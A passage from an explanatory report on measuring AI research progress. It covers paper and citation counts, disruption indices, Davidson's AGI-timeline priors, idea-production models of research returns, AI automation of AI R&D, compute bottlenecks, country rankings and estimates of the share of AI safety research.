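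AI is larger than that, at about 258,000 papers a year, although this AI Index total covers many subfields with their own literatures. If the pattern holds, it should be very hard for new AI papers to displace established ones. Yet AI systems improved faster than ever while the field was this large.

These findings can both be true, because citations measure researchers' attention, while time horizons measure what models can do. A laboratory can test a new method by training a small model with it, even before the method is well known. Fields without such quick tests depend more on readers' attention, so crowding may harm them more than it harms AI. Crowding could still harm AI if it leads researchers to overlook ideas that need years of work before they beat the standard method on any test.

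Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) applied the same index to all of science in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years after publication. The average score of papers fell by between 92% and 100% from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field. The average score of patents fell by between 79% (in computers and communications) and 92% from 1980 to 2010.

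Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers had stayed roughly constant. The average therefore fell largely because the number of other papers grew. On this evidence, science is still producing breakthroughs, but their number has not grown in proportion to the number of papers.

Critics dispute the size of the decline and whether it is real. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that scores fall automatically as reference lists get longer. If the paper in the example had listed more references, ten of the 30 papers that cited it but none of its sources might count as citing both, and another 50 papers might count as citing only the sources. F would then be 20, B 30 and R 100, and the score would drop from 0.10 to −0.07 even though the paper's contribution was the same.

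*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports another problem. If a database has no references for a paper, B and R are zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common in older records, so better record-keeping alone would make science look less disruptive over time.

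Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remained after they excluded these papers. The decline may well be real, but the original estimates of more than 90% are probably too high. Like paper counts, the index can shift when publishing habits change, even if research stays the same, so a more sophisticated indicator is not necessarily more reliable.

AI tools may add to the crowding in other sciences. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

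Their fields did not benefit in the same way. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then measured how widely the points spread. The range of topics was 4.63% narrower in AI research than in other research. Scientists also engaged with one another 22% less, as measured by how often papers that build on the same work cite each other. One likely reason is that AI works best on questions with plenty of data, which draws researchers to the same topics.

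The threefold difference in output does not measure AI's effect on a typical scientist, because people who adopt new tools early may already have been more productive or had larger laboratories. Kusumegi and colleagues tracked authors before and after they started writing with AI and found that their output rose by 36% to 60%. The narrowing is small, and it concerns sciences that use AI rather than AI research itself. Still, it is a case in which individual output rose while the breadth of a field shrank.

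### Research that never becomes a paper

Paper counts also miss much of the work behind the best AI systems. Stanford HAI found that companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while universities on their own made one. But companies wrote only 11.5% of AI papers in 2024 and six of that year's 100 most-cited AI papers, down from 19 in 2022.

The figure of six understates companies' part in influential research. Google alone appears on seven of the 100 papers and Microsoft on five, so the six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities. Companies' share of all papers also varies by country, and reaches about a quarter in the United States. Companies still publish many papers, but a shrinking share of them explains how their leading models work.

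AI developers have only recently begun to disclose less about their models. OpenAI described GPT-3's design, size and training in a paper at NeurIPS 2020, but withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). According to Stanford HAI, about as many notable models came with open training code as with none in 2020, but in 2025 developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for only four.

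A slowdown in published AI research could be misleading, because secrecy can hide growth. For example, the leading laboratories no longer report how many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) their models have, so models may have kept getting larger even though the largest reported totals have stayed near one trillion for three years. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training, and that has continued to rise.

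The companies have a clear motive to withhold their results. When Pachocki released OpenAI's loss figures, he acknowledged that they would show competitors where the company stood. He published them anyway because he wanted AI developers to agree on safety measures. Until then, outsiders had no direct record of nearly four years of pretraining at OpenAI, one of the field's most important laboratories.

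Evidence shown to outside experts does not always become public. Anthropic allowed METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, in order to remove information that could help other developers. According to Newsroom America, the study concluded that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic may have doubled. If so, one of the largest changes in how fast AI develops is barely recorded in the research literature.

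Companies that keep their research secret can still use any public paper, so open research can contribute to the most capable models. But these companies can make major advances without adding to the paper count. University researchers may later rediscover a company's secret method and publish several papers on it, which raises the count without improving the best systems.

### The case for paper counts

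Paper counts looked most useful between 2012 and 2020. After AlexNet's success, the number of NeurIPS papers grew more than fivefold from 2013 to 2020, while AI systems went from recognising objects in photographs to writing passable essays. The leading laboratories published their main methods, including those of AlexNet and GPT-3, so papers and progress were closely connected. But the rise in papers came after the first breakthrough, and was better evidence that researchers had taken up a successful idea than that another was coming.

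Counts also record people entering a field. Tang and colleagues found that 46,097 researchers posted their first AI preprint on arXiv in 2019, or 29% of all authors in a collection going back to 1993. Some were experienced researchers who had only just started using arXiv, and most authors in the collection had written no more than five preprints. But so many new people in one year give the field a much larger pool from which its next important researchers can come, and tests of current models would not show this growth.

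Ideas also seem to spread faster. Tang and colleagues found that AI preprints from 2014 to 2019 received their first citation after about 0.2 years on average, five times sooner than those from 2000 to 2007. The true difference is probably smaller, because the researchers collected their data in February 2020. A paper from late 2019 could count toward the average only if it had been cited within weeks, so recent papers that would take years to be cited were left out.

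There is also direct evidence that public research makes AI better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They measured how much less computing power models needed to reach the same performance when trained with newer methods and text. Better model design and training cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7, and better data cut it by a factor of 12. The models were small and the tests fairly easy, so the gains may differ for the largest systems.

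The number of NeurIPS papers also rose 3.7-fold from 2019 to 2025, but the match with the gain from better models is a coincidence. Two rising series can easily seem connected. The larger gain came from collecting and filtering text, and a data set that thousands of researchers use may add only one paper to the count.

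## How forecasters use counts of papers, researchers and money

Forecasters mostly treat counts of papers, researchers and money as a measure of the effort put into research. Some use the amount of effort to estimate the probability that researchers will soon build a particular kind of AI. Others use it to estimate how much improvement extra research brings. Some also search the papers for topics that researchers may take up next.

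### Counting failures since 1956

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated when somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined it as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learned only how much effort researchers had put in and that they had not yet built AGI. Davidson asked what probability the person should give to somebody developing AGI by 2036.

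In the simplest version, each year is a trial that either produces AGI or fails. As Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains, every trial has the same chance of success, p, but nobody knows what p is. Each failure is some evidence that p is low. After n failures, the expected chance of success on the next trial is

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

where 1/N is the first-trial probability, the chance one would have given to the first year of research. The number v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson preferred values from 0.5 to 1 and mostly used 1.

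The mathematician Laplace's older rule sets N at 2, which gives an even chance of success in the first year. Davidson rejected this because it implies a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years. He looked instead at comparable projects, including 11 major scientific and technical achievements that took a median of 75 years. His central choice was a first-year chance of 1/300, which gives an even chance of success within 299 years.

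By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the following year was 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance that all 16 years up to 2036 would fail was

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

### How growth in researchers raises the probability

This version gives a year with a few dozen AI researchers the same weight as a year with many thousands. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. A faster-growing field has more of these trials each year. He set the chance per trial so that the answer would stay at 4.2% if the total grew by 4.3% a year, the average growth in the number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014.

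If the total grows at a yearly rate g instead, each calendar year counts as

ln(1 + g) / ln(1.043)

ordinary years. At 11% growth this is about 2.5. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159 failures, the next 16 years contain about 40 trials, and the probability is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The table repeats the calculation for the other growth rates that Davidson considered.

| Growth per year | Ordinary years per calendar year | Failures by 2020 | Trials from 2021 to 2036 | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
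|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.7 | 45 | 11 | 3.2% |
| 7% | 1.6 | 103 | 26 | 6.0% |
| 11% | 2.5 | 159 | 40 | 7.9% |
| 16% | 3.5 | 226 | 56 | 9.7% |
| 21% | 4.5 | 290 | 72 | 11% |

Growth seven times as fast makes AGI only about three and a half times as likely, because faster growth also means more failed attempts so far. If growth has been constant since 1956, the probability cannot exceed 20% however fast that growth is, because only 16 of the 80 years counted from 1956 lie ahead. If growth instead sped up recently, from 7% until 2020 to 21% afterwards, the formula gives about 15%.

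Davidson found no source that directly reported growth in the number of AI researchers. Data on papers, conference attendance and staff suggested growth of 3% to 21% a year. He preferred the AI Index's figure for peer-reviewed papers, 11.4% a year over two decades. This choice assumes that papers per researcher stay roughly constant, an assumption that is no longer safe now that AI helps to write papers. Using the 8.8% rate from the newer AI Index series would lower the result to 7%.

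Davidson also defined trials by computing power, as 1% increases in the largest amount used to develop a single AI system. With this definition, his central estimate was 15%, because computing was becoming cheaper while budgets rose. He combined the three versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other assumptions he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

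### How forecasts have moved since 2021

Some of these assumptions are already out of date. In the more cautious of Davidson's two spending scenarios, the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about five times that on its final training runs in 2024.

Davidson also co-wrote a much more urgent forecast, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It predicts that AI systems will automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. It cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can, by mid-2028, complete research projects that take people months. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because automating AI research is a narrower goal than AGI, but the outlook has clearly changed.

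The 2021 method could not have produced this change. Counting 2021 to 2026 as six more years without AGI lowers the calendar-year version's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, although AI improved enormously in those years. This happens because the method ignores all evidence of how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are approaching it, which Davidson listed among its weaknesses. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI, but today it more likely makes them too low.

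The method is still useful against the common argument that decades of failure are strong evidence that AGI is far off. In Davidson's calculations, the failures alone could not justify a probability much below 5%. A lower figure required believing, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Davidson's model gives the chance of a single event, but economists more often study how much gradual improvement a given amount of research produces. In the best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity, the rate of improvement per researcher. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a pattern called Moore's law. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as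 in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 94%.

Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' pay, so that a pay rise would not count as extra research. In medicine, where spending on one disease is hard to separate from spending on another, they measured research input by counting publications and clinical trials, although another study might count papers as output.

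Research productivity fell in most of the cases studied, but not all. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* points out that cotton and wheat yields rose steadily for long periods without any increase in research. It also considers the objection that researchers have goals other than the one measured, such as making crops resist pests. Research on corn has grown six- to twentyfold, so for productivity to have stayed constant, the share aimed at yields would have to have fallen by 83% to 95%, which seems too large a drop.

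Economists' growth models allow for another objection, that steady percentage growth is an unfair standard. A cook who invents one recipe a year adds 10% to a collection of ten but only 1% to a collection of a hundred, even though inventing has become no harder. In these models, researchers' tools and knowledge improve along with the economy, which should be enough for the same number of people to sustain a constant percentage rate, but the data contradict that prediction.

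### The idea-production model

Economists describe the link between research and progress with an equation introduced by Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as the efficiency of a program, and R is the research input. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers at a given moment speeds up progress. If λ is below 1, doubling their number less than doubles the speed of progress, perhaps because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as the technology advances, and θ is a constant.

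Suppose A and R both grow at steady rates, g_A and g_R. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be too. That requires R^λ to grow exactly as fast as A^β, or λ × g_R = β × g_A. Rearranging gives

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R

The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is the return to research effort. If r is 2, the level of technology doubles twice each time research input doubles.

Tamay Besiroglu applied this approach to machine learning in a 2020 master's thesis. According to What's New Under the Sun, he measured research effort by the number of different authors with papers on a topic in Web of Science and arXiv, and progress by results on standard tests, including 56 for computer vision. Research effort in computer vision rose about tenfold but progress did not speed up, so improvement per researcher must have fallen by roughly the same factor. He found the same pattern in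 language processing.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied software efficiency, meaning how little computing software needs to reach a given level of performance. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day for the chess program Stockfish, and by the number of authors in OpenAlex for four other fields. The table compares their estimates of r with the results of dividing one growth rate by the other.

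| Field | Estimate of r | 90% range | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.66 |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.51 |

The chess estimate is the most reliable because it uses 255 measurements of progress, while each of the others depends on a single average rate. The simple ratio also does worst for chess, at almost three times the fitted value. The ratio works well when both series grow steadily, but Stockfish improved in jumps, including a large one in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

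A good fit also does not prove that the research caused the progress. Erdil and colleagues re-examined Bloom's data on productivity across the US economy and could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Productivity and research had risen so closely together that 67 years of data held about as much information on their separate effects as three independent observations. The evidence of an effect was stronger for Stockfish (p = 0.004), although its developers may have run more tests when progress looked likely.

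### The same progress with different inputs

The estimate of r depends as much on how analysts measure input as on progress itself. In a hypothetical laboratory, software becomes twice as efficient every year, so g_A is ln 2, or 0.693. Each year the laboratory also publishes 10% more papers, employs 40% more research staff and spends 150% more on research.

| Measure of input | Growth per year | g_R | r = g_A / g_R |
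|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10% | 0.095 | 7.3 |
| Research staff | 40% | 0.336 | 2.1 |
| Research spending | 150% | 0.916 | 0.76 |

The laboratory gets more than seven doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort if effort is measured by its papers, but less than one if it is measured by its spending. The paper count probably understates the growth in effort, because the laboratory may keep its best work secret. Spending may overstate it if pay or chip prices have risen. The staff count leaves out the computers that the staff use.

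If all three trends continue, the three values of r give the same forecast, a doubling every year. The forecasts differ if one trend changes and the others don't. If the laboratory froze hiring but kept increasing its budget at the same rate, the model based on staff would predict an eventual slowdown, while the one based on spending would still predict a doubling every year.

Real estimates are just as sensitive to what is counted. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose work OpenAlex filed under both computer vision and deep learning. Their simple ratio implies that this number doubled about every 13 months from 2012 to 2022, a fast rate because deep learning started from a very small base. Using the growth of all AI papers instead would raise r from about 1.4 to 11. They warn that narrow measures of a new field often grow much faster than broad ones, and they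 had too little data to test which was better.

Author counts also give a student who helped with one paper the same weight as a researcher who has led a team for years. The preprints that Tang and colleagues collected had 157,856 authors, of whom only 18,897 had written more than five. If the share of occasional authors rises, the count will overstate the growth in research effort and make r look too low.

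### Predicting what researchers will study

None of these models can forecast which subjects researchers will turn to. Krenn and colleagues tried to do this with their network of linked AI concepts. A new link often marks a new line of work, such as the first use of a method on a particular problem. The 64,000 concepts form about two billion possible pairs, and the task is to predict which unlinked pairs researchers will connect next.

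Krenn and colleagues tested ten prediction methods by giving each one the network as it stood in an earlier year. Each method ranked pairs of unconnected concepts by how likely they were to appear together in a later paper. The researchers scored each method by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen pair that did become connected above one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The best methods scored above 0.9.

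A score that high can still come with many false alarms, because most pairs never become connected. If 1,000 of 100,000 pairs will become connected, a method that finds 80% of these and wrongly selects 10% of the others would make 800 correct predictions and 9,900 wrong ones. A researcher who chose from those predictions at random would be right about one time in 13. The top of the ranking should be more accurate, but the overall score does not show by how much.

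The most successful methods relied on features that people had chosen by hand. These were largely counts, such as how many links each concept already had and how many neighbours two concepts shared. Concepts with many links tend to gain more, and concepts that share neighbours tend to become linked, so the methods are good at extending current trends but much weaker at anticipating a change of direction. They also cannot predict a concept that nobody has yet named.

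A correct prediction also doesn't show that the research is good, because one weak paper is enough to create a link. Newer AI systems have begun to predict which ideas will work, which is harder. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations these systems do so more accurately than human experts. A developer that can choose its experiments better will make more progress with the same staff and computers, but this improvement would not show up in counts of papers or people.

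### When AI systems do the research

Choosing ideas is one of several research tasks that AI has started to take over. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development work under only broad human direction, up from 1% in March.

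Headcounts don't measure this kind of growth. Suppose 1,000 researchers do the same amount of work throughout, while AI's share of the total rises from 1% to 26% in five months. Total work then rises by 34%, from the equivalent of 1,010 researchers to 1,351. A model that measured input by staff would have g_R = 0, and the formula for r would divide by zero. The increase in useful research could be much smaller than 34%, because AI may do many tasks that nobody would otherwise have thought worth the time.

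Paper counts can understate research, because AI labour inside a company may produce no papers, and overstate it, because AI tools elsewhere produce papers that took little effort. One automated system has generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. In measures based on authors, that work would count as the output of whichever people put their names on it.

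AI labour also changes the idea-production model itself, because progress can now increase the research input. If AI systems did all the research and became twice as efficient, a company could run twice as many of them on the same chips. R would then be proportional to A, and the equation would become

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up as the technology improves if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, and gradually slows if r is below 1. Under the middle estimates from Erdil and colleagues, the growth rate would double each time efficiency rose about fivefold in computer vision, but in chess it would halve after efficiency had risen almost 4,000-fold. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, especially for computer vision, where the separate estimates of λ and β are very uncertain.

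Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited. The estimates also come from research done by people and may not hold for research done by AI systems.

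Partial automation has a weaker effect, because the remaining human work limits how fast the whole project can go. A project might take 100 days, 20 of them on tasks only people can do. If AI does the other tasks ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days. If AI does them a thousand times as fast, it still takes just over 20. Teaching AI to do half of the human-only tasks, even at the original tenfold speed, would cut the project to 19 days.

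*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this distinction. In the model, a 1% improvement in technology raises the research input from each unit of computing by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. A forecaster would therefore need to know both which tasks AI can do and how much AI labour a company can afford. The model does not consider whether a shortage of computing power for experiments and training would limit progress.

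### Whether computing power or labour is the limit

Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If labour limits progress, such an expansion could transform it. But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and adding researchers would not increase the supply of chips.

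*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computing used to run AI systems that do research from the computing used for experiments and for training new models. A shortage of any of these, or of data or human labour, could slow progress. Doubling the efficiency of the AI researchers would let a company run twice as many of them on the same chips, but it would not by itself allow twice as many large experiments.

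How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If σ is high, more or better researchers can make up for a lack of chips, for example by designing smaller experiments. If σ is close to zero, research needs researchers and chips in nearly fixed proportions, so extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI developers. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes. In a second model, which allowed for the growing size of the largest experiments, σ was about zero, meaning that one could hardly replace the other. They had little data on companies' research computing and wages.

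Those who expect labour to matter more point out that researchers can already use small experiments to predict how larger models will behave, and that AI may improve these predictions. More efficient training would also let researchers do more with the same chips. Others argue that some methods work well in small models but fail in large ones, so at least some tests must use larger models as models grow. A large training run can also take three months or more, and extra researchers cannot simply split it up to finish sooner.

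Judging by company budgets, computing power already seems to be a serious constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more on computing for research than on staff in 2025. But labour might still be able to replace some of that computing, even if it takes up a large share of spending. Leading companies also pay researchers extraordinary salaries, which they would have little reason to do if research speed depended on chips alone. A large increase in AI labour would probably speed up research considerably at first, then by less and less as more experiments had to wait for computing power.

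Better estimates would need figures that companies rarely publish. Chan and colleagues say that measuring r properly requires knowing how a company divides its research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Experiments and these AI systems can use the same chips, so even a detailed total for computing would not show how much was spent on each.

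## What governments and safety researchers conclude from the figures

Forecasters use counts of papers and researchers to estimate how fast AI will improve. Governments more often use them to compare countries. The Chinese State Council's 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* cites the country's second place in the world for research papers and invention patents as a sign of its progress in AI. Stanford HAI describes the AI Index as "relied on by governments, research institutions, and companies around the world". Safety researchers use similar counts to judge whether AI safety research is keeping up with the rest of the field.

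### Which country is ahead

The table gives figures from the 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, which compares countries in several ways. A dash means the edition gives no comparable figure.

| Measure | China | Europe | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 11.1% | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Share of citations, 2024 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 12.6% | – |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | – | 46 | 4 |
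| Notable models, 2025 | 30 | 2 | 50 | – |

In 2024, 39.3% of papers had no known country, more than twice China's share. Leaving these papers out raises China's share to 29%, Europe's to 18%, and those of India and the United States to about 12% each. These adjusted shares are accurate only if the unassigned papers come from the same mix of countries as the rest, which nobody has established.

China would probably still lead the United States if the data were better. The United States would overtake it only if the US share of the unassigned papers were more than 27 percentage points larger than China's, for example 41% against 13%. Europe would need a margin of only about 17 points, so China's lead over Europe is less secure. India's lead over the United States is too small to be meaningful, since a margin of about one point would reverse it.

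Missing country data also distorts trends over time. The US share of all AI papers fell by three percentage points between 2023 and 2024, while the group of papers with no assigned country almost doubled. Among papers with a known country, the US share fell by about one point, from 13% to 12%.

### Why the leader changes with the measure

A country's paper count depends heavily on how many researchers it has, and total citations rise with the number of papers. Analysts who want to measure influence therefore often look only at highly cited work, but the result depends on where they set the cutoff. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language AI articles and identifies the most-cited 10% from each year. The table uses ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024.

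| Country | Share of all AI articles | Share of the most-cited 10% | Portion of its own articles in that 10% | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 25% | 33% | 13% | 22.3 |
| United States | 14% | 24% | 16% | 33.9 |
| India | 10% | 6% | 6% | 11.4 |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 8% | 18% | 34.2 |

China has the most articles in the most-cited tenth, but the United States has the most papers in Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most cited. The United Kingdom has the highest citation average of the four. China's articles are more likely than average to reach the top tenth, which suggests that its lead does not consist only of weak papers.

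The US lead in the top 100 is also shrinking. The US count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. If at least six of those had no author from mainland China, China and Hong Kong together would have more papers than the US. The ranking may also change as the 2024 papers collect more citations.

Notable models depend more on money and computing power, which are concentrated in a few American companies. A region can therefore produce widely cited research but few notable models. Europe received almost as large a share of citations as China but produced two notable models in 2025.

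These figures support specific conclusions, such as that China publishes the most AI papers and the United States builds the most notable models, but not a general claim that either country is ahead. ETO's *Documentation* advises against using its data alone to make such judgments, because the data omit research published only in Chinese and research that never becomes public.

### Combining the figures into one score

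The first AI Index report, in 2017, combined three measures into an "AI Vibrancy Index" for the field as a whole. The index averaged the growth since 2000 in AI papers, enrolment in introductory AI courses at several American universities, and venture capital for AI start-ups.

The index gave each series the same weight, but the series that had grown fastest had the most effect on it. Suppose papers have grown threefold since the starting year, enrolment sixfold and investment twelvefold, so that the index stands at 7. If investment then falls by half, the index drops to 5. If papers fall by half instead, it drops only to 6.5.

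The AI Index team was later wary of ranking countries. In an earlier description of its country comparison, on a web page titled *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, the team warned that reducing such varied measures to one number could be "highly subjective or skewed". Users could choose their own settings instead. They still can in the tool Stanford HAI relaunched in November 2024, but it also provides a default ranking.

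Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, explain how the ranking works. The tool compared 36 countries using 42 indicators in eight groups, called pillars. For each indicator, a country's score is

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

so the leading country gets 100 and the last gets zero. A weighted average of the indicators gives the score for each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars gives the final score. All the weights range from 0 to 10.

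The research pillar includes papers, citations, patents and notable models. The economy pillar covers people and money, including the four types of deal in the AI Index investment series. Most figures on people come from LinkedIn, so they depend partly on how many of a country's AI workers use it.

This method makes every score relative to the leader. Private AI investment in 2023 was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. If the lowest country had no investment, China would score about 12. If US investment then doubled, China's score would fall to about 6, even though Chinese companies had received as much money as before.

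Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median. They considered education and responsible AI important but gave both less weight because many countries lacked data. When a country has no figure for an indicator, the tool gives it the median of the other countries, so it can get an average score for something it hardly does.

### How weights reverse a ranking

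The AI Index's figures for China and the United States show the effect of weights. The table applies the tool's formula to four indicators, assuming for simplicity that the lowest country has a value of zero on each.

| Indicator or result | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 100 | 41 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 100 | 16 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 4 | 100 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 60 | 100 |
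| **Average with equal weights** | 66 | 64 |
| **Average with double weight on investment** | 54 | 71 |
| **Average with double weight on patents** | 73 | 55 |

China is slightly ahead when all four indicators count equally. Doubling the weight on investment puts the United States ahead by 17 points, and doubling the weight on patents puts China ahead by 18. A reasonable person could defend any of these weightings.

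The full tool gave a clearer result for 2023, scoring the United States at 70.1 and China at 40.2. The United States also led on all three of the tool's narrower indices, which cover innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and public engagement, so its first place doesn't depend on how users weight those three areas.

Lower positions are much less certain. The United Arab Emirates came fifth with 22.72 and France sixth with 22.54, so a small change in weights could reverse their order. The Emirates also ranked highly for minority stakes and public offerings, which may reflect a few large deals more than the amount of AI research in the country. When the tool adjusts for population, Luxembourg comes first and the United States third.

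Rankings from different editions of the Global AI Vibrancy Tool are hard to compare because the method changes. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and used fewer indicators. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that the number of indicators fell from 42 to 23, and that education, workforce and diversity were merged into a single "talent" pillar. India rose from fourth to third, but some of the rise may come from the new method, because the talent pillar suits India's strengths.

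A composite index can also reward governments for the wrong things. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI*, criticises indexes of countries' AI readiness for rewarding formal strategies and patents while overlooking countries that focus on using AI. He argues that this bias particularly disadvantages Latin America and the Caribbean. The 2024 vibrancy tool is open to the same criticism, since a country could raise its score by adopting a national AI strategy or mentioning AI in parliament.

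### Safety's share of AI papers

In 2024 ETO estimated that safety made up 2% of AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that the figure raised questions about the priorities of governments and companies. Estimates now range from 2% to more than 12%, mostly because analysts disagree about which papers to count.

ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines the field broadly, as research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with as few harmful side effects as possible. This includes reliability, bias, explaining a system's decisions, and alignment, which means making AI follow human values and intentions. The definition leaves out most research on privacy and on the indirect effects of AI, such as political instability.

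ETO's staff labelled sample papers and used them to develop a classifier. Even a good classifier can badly miscount a small category. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 AI papers concern safety. A classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly selects 1% of the others would label 2,780 papers as safety papers, 980 of them wrongly.

By this method, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, still about 2% of all AI research. Newer country data from ETO's *AI safety* imply about 56,000 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 3% of the total. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that ETO revised its data and expanded its classification of research fields between the two counts, which may explain part of the increase.

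Stanford HAI uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. The category covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. The count rose 19%, from 1,278 in 2024 to 1,521 in 2025. These papers made up about 8% of accepted papers at each of the four general AI conferences.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a narrower definition that concentrates on advanced AI and on systems that pursue unintended goals. It puts fairness and much work on reliability in separate categories. It used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR by their titles and abstracts, and 2,328 were classified as safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) studied only generative AI and identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439.

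| Estimate | What counts | Papers searched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2018–2023 | Safety, broadly defined | English-language AI articles | about 2% |
| ETO, 2019–2024 | Safety, broadly defined | English-language AI articles, revised data | about 3% |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | Responsible AI | Four general AI conferences | about 8% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 2026 | Safety of advanced AI | ICLR and ICML | 8.3% |
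| Strauss and colleagues, 2020–March 2025 | Safety and reliability | Generative AI papers | 12.5% |

ETO has one of the broadest definitions of AI safety research but reports the smallest share, because it searches a much larger literature. About 10% of the AI articles in its data apply AI to medicine, for example. Many of these use established methods on a particular disease, and the researchers may have no reason to study the safety of AI itself. A low share of the whole literature therefore doesn't mean that researchers who develop advanced AI neglect safety to the same extent.

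### Is safety research falling behind?

ETO's figures suggest that safety research is becoming a larger share of AI research. Nine countries are on both its list of leading producers of AI safety articles and its list for AI as a whole, and safety articles grew faster than AI articles overall in all nine. In the United States, safety articles grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024 and all AI articles by 35%. In China, the increases were 365% and 119%.

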